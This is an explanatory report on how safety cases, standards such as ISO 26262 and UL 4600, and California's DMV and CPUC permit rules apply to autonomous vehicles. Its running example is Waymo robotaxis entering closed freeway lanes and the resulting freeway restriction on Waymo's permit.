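Waymo's cars have a low injury rate on city streets but have also entered closed freeway lanes, and no formula combines these findings into one score. Before releasing new software, a developer has to weigh both, along with simulations, track tests and design reviews. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the argument must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death.

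### A safety case for closed lanes

A safety case might claim that "the vehicle does not enter closed lanes at speed". "At speed" could mean above 15 miles an hour, and a "closed lane" could be any lane that road crews or police have closed with cones, barriers, signs or vehicles. The claim then rests on four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: perception reports the cones, signs and vehicles early enough for the car to stop | Track tests by day, at night and in rain | Every cone in the tests was clean and upright |
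| Interpretation: the software recognises that these objects close the lane | Recorded closures labelled by people, and simulations that vary the gaps between cones | The collection leaves out closures that the cars failed to notice |
| Response: the car stays out of the lane or leaves it safely | Simulations that give the planner the true closure and add other hazards | The simulations never included a lorry drifting towards the car |
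| Fallback: if an earlier step fails, the car slows to 15 miles an hour before it enters | Tests in which engineers delete the closure from the car's data | The fallback relies on the same recognition that failed |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the kind of challenge in the last column a "defeater". An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt a claim, while a rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite. If every test used clean cones, that undercuts the detection claim, and engineers can respond with more tests. A recording of the car driving into a closure rebuts the main claim, and engineers would need to repair the car or narrow the claim, for example by limiting it to city streets.

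In an invented example, a fleet passes 1,000 closures. Perception misses the markers at 1, the software misinterprets them at 10, and the planner responds wrongly at 1, so without a fallback 12 cars would enter at speed. A fallback that worked in 90 per cent of these cases would reduce that to an average of 1.2. But Waymo's June update slows the car only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If a fallback of this kind works for 90 per cent of wrong responses but only 20 per cent of missed or misinterpreted closures, an average of 8.9 cars would still enter at speed. Perfect detection of the markers would reduce that to 8.1, while halving the misinterpretations would reduce it to 4.9.

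Interpretation is the weakest part of this example, and probably in practice too. Most published tests of unfamiliar objects measure detection, but several of the recalls concerned cars that detected a hazard or signal and misinterpreted it. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says the cars can identify what is on the road but often "can't understand context". A fallback that did not depend on the car's own recognition would strengthen the case more than another thousand pictures of cones would. For example, the fallback could check each route against the road authority's list of closures.

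All four sub-claims concern the vehicle itself. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) calls this the product argument and adds arguments about the development process, conformance with standards and laws, context, and soundness. For closed lanes, the process argument would cover how engineers choose and repeat the tests after each update. The context argument would justify the definition of a closed lane, and the soundness argument would explain why the four sub-claims are enough to support the main claim.

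### How developers decide to release software

Developers share no pass mark. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* described decisions based on requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement. A weak result does not have to stop a release altogether, because the developer can restrict the operational design domain, collect more data or redesign the system. For example, a company with strong evidence for city streets and weak evidence for freeway closures could release its cars only in the city.

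*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo decides whether to approve a release. Waymo examines the results of its various safety methods, applies engineering judgement to the particular roads and conditions, and approves the release if it finds no unreasonable risk. It then monitors whether the cars meet the metrics on which it based the approval. Waymo also has an internal safety board. In 2025, Waymo published a more general set of release criteria that other developers could adapt.

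Aurora has published the outline of its safety case. The outline divides the claim that its trucks are acceptably safe into five parts: they drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously, remain safe despite misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. An outsider can use the outline to check whether Aurora has left out a topic, but not whether its evidence is good.

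The same limitation applies to Waymo's own decision to return to freeways in the summer of 2026. In SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), the company attributes its readiness to software updates that include "advanced scene recognition" and changes to routing. No public record appears to show how many failures Waymo would have accepted or whether anyone at the company objected. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo misjudged good evidence or approved the release on weak evidence.

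### What the standards require

Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 means people can hardly control it). A table converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. Hazards with low ratings get the label QM, for "quality management", and the standard adds no special safety requirements for them.

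Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that engineers wrongly treat QM components as harmless. Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature there. The car could then leave its lane and hit another vehicle, even though no part has broken. The team rates this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM because a human driver is still supervising.

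ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind and, for the same severity and controllability ratings, requires engineers to assess the remaining risk. The criticism therefore applies to companies that stop after ISO 26262, not to the two standards together. The researchers chose the ratings themselves and assumed that the remaining risk was too high, so the example shows that such a gap is possible but not how common it is. The example also applies less directly to a robotaxi, because if nobody can take control, the controllability rating rises to C3 and the same table gives level A instead of QM.

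The example also shows how hard it is to turn a risk target into requirements for a component. The software must identify the type of road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, ten hours contain 180,000 outputs, so the 99 per cent requirement alone would allow 1,800 errors. The target for the whole feature is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the feature meets the target only if no more than one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event.

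ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A road closure with an unusually wide gap between cones may remain unknown until a car drives through the gap. Engineers can then add it to their tests, but nobody can count the hazardous scenarios that are still unknown.

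The standard also allows several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and these can lead to different decisions. "Positive risk balance" requires a system's benefits to outweigh the new risks it introduces. Waymo could argue that hundreds of avoided injury crashes outweigh 11 entries into closed lanes, none of which led to a collision. "As low as reasonably practicable" would still require Waymo to prevent those entries if it could do so at reasonable cost, however good its overall record.

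ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for components that use artificial intelligence. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers must link every safety requirement to the training data that supports it, and every data requirement to a safety requirement. If the car must recognise closures at night, for example, they must be able to show which night-time closures are in the data. Developers must also monitor the system in service and reapprove any modified version before it returns to operation.

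UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case. It lists topics that the argument must address and requires independent assessment, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance. A developer could follow the standard and still choose too lenient a limit on entries into closed lanes, but the limit would be stated, so an assessor could question it.

None of these standards removes the uncertainty. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) describe gaps between the assurance available for AI-based systems and that for conventional safety-critical systems. They recommend causal models of the vehicle and its surroundings to help engineers check whether their safety requirements are complete. For closed lanes, such a model might show how the road crew's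 equipment, cone spacing, darkness and traffic contribute to the software's mistakes. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because roads and AI systems are so complex, so they want developers to state the weaknesses of their safety arguments and revise those arguments repeatedly.

### Does a safety case discipline judgement?

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the product, so the case can end up justifying a decision that managers have already made. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) favours structured safety arguments, but also mentions that decision makers need ways to avoid personal and company liability. A safety case written to avoid liability may be more useful for defending the company in court than for finding dangerous faults.

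The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Having to produce a safety case did not stop that assumption from shaping their search for hazards.

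*SCAV'18* (2018), a workshop report on autonomous-vehicle control, says safety cases are typically the judgements of expert committees and warns that they offer no guarantee. Supporters can accept this and still defend safety cases, because a company without one also relies on judgement but writes down fewer assumptions for others to challenge. In the closed-lane case, a reviewer can see that the fallback depends on recognition and ask for a test in which recognition fails.

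*Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, as a natural concern. External reviewers help, but they usually visit only periodically and towards the end of development. *Assurance 2.0* therefore recommends searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety argument, throughout development and writing a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) proposes the same for road vehicles.

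There was strong evidence for a counter-case against Waymo's return to freeways. Its cars had entered closures in May despite the measures Waymo took in April, which gave reason to doubt that the June update would work. But a counter-case has little effect if managers can dismiss it without explanation. A developer can reduce that risk by setting the acceptable number of failures before the tests begin and giving someone outside the release team the power to stop the release.

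*Assurance 2.0* warns that too much caution can fill a safety case with unnecessary evidence and lead to the rejection of good systems. Given Waymo's record on city streets, unnecessarily delaying deployment there could itself lead to injuries.

### Permission before or after deployment

Regulators differ in how much of this evidence they examine before a vehicle carries passengers. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software first. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls. This lets developers release improvements quickly, but people may be exposed to a defect before the regulator finds it.

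Countries that use type approval require an authority to approve a vehicle model before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) divides the regulation's requirements into specific ones, which a vehicle can pass or fail in a test, and general ones, which also need an argument. An authority can check the required following distance in a large set of test cases. By the same reasoning, a test could show whether a car recognises one layout of cones, but a claim that it recognises closures in general would need an argument about untested layouts.

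The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, originally limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. National traffic law still determines where approved vehicles may operate. China divides control between national and local authorities. Its industry ministry approved the first two models with conditional automation in December 2025, for specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing, while cities license robotaxi trials and services.

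Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because that average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. The government published a draft statement of the principles on 17 June 2026, according to Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles* (2026). The draft matters for closed lanes because a careful driver rarely has a good reason to enter one.

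### California's permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers. Inside Global Tech reports that the DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026 and that these left the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

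California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most applicants to complete 50,000 test miles on public roads, a distance Waymo's fleet drives in about two hours. Average human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so completing it without one would be weak evidence of safety. Applicants must also describe their safety case, including the safety of their AI, and the article on testing calls for an explanation of how they test for known and unknown unsafe scenarios.

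Companies give the DMV a description of their evidence rather than all of it because the full material can be long and highly technical, the department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It also acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so each company must explain which standards and methods it used. The department may consult outside experts, but how much they help will depend on whether they can ask for the data behind a doubtful claim.

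A permit does not expire, but a company needs approval for changes such as adding a type of road, expanding the area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Ordinary software updates do not need approval unless they change one of these conditions. Under these rules, the same would have applied to the update that led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. Requiring approval for every update would delay repairs as well as new defects, so the DMV relies heavily on the company's own release process.

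Waymo received permission for freeways in stages. In March 2024, the CPUC approved driving at up to 65 miles an hour and rejected a request from Los Angeles for a formal hearing on disputed facts, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. The CPUC approved a further Waymo filing, effective 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). In the accompanying *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), Waymo stated that only the geographic areas had changed since the DMV approved the description in March 2025. The description approved then predates the spring entries into construction zones.

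### Police notices and targeted restrictions

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the vehicle endangered others. The article on deployment sets no fine for a notice, but the notice gives the DMV evidence that does not depend on the car detecting its own mistake. For example, an officer who sees a car enter a closed lane can report it even if the car recorded the lane as open.

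Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels just over two miles. This fallback does not depend on the cars recognising cones, but it is meant for sudden emergencies, so companies still need a reliable list of planned roadworks.

The DMV can restrict a permit instead of suspending it. It can limit the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, or require a person in the vehicle. It may act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", defined as a substantial likelihood that severe injury may occur before an investigation is complete. It can therefore impose a restriction even if there have been no collisions.

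The DMV used this kind of targeted power on 11 November, when it changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways. Philip Koopman welcomed the move as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", WFTV reports. The restriction fits the evidence better than a full suspension would, because the failures that prompted it happened on freeways. The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall for their driving software. This lets it act on known defects, but it could also make companies more reluctant to file recalls voluntarily.

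Waymo had five days after receiving the order to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days. The restriction would have stayed in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, Waymo must submit data describing how it has corrected the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction.

CBS News reports that the DMV requires the cars to detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. This covers two sub-claims of the worked safety case, detection and response, and implies a third, interpretation, because a car must interpret a closure to respond to it correctly. Neither the rules nor the DMV's public statements specify how many closures the cars must pass, how varied these must be or how many failures are acceptable.

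Waymo can gather some of this evidence with trained specialists behind the wheel, but reports differ on where. CBS News describes the order as a ban on operating or testing driverless vehicles, which seems to allow supervised tests in California. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* mentions supervised testing only outside the state. Tests elsewhere could miss local features, such as how California police conduct traffic breaks. At 100 different closures a night, supervised cars would need 30 nights to collect the 3,000 clean passes that support a claim of a failure rate below one in 1,000. Passing the same ten closures 300 times each would take as much driving but provide much weaker evidence.
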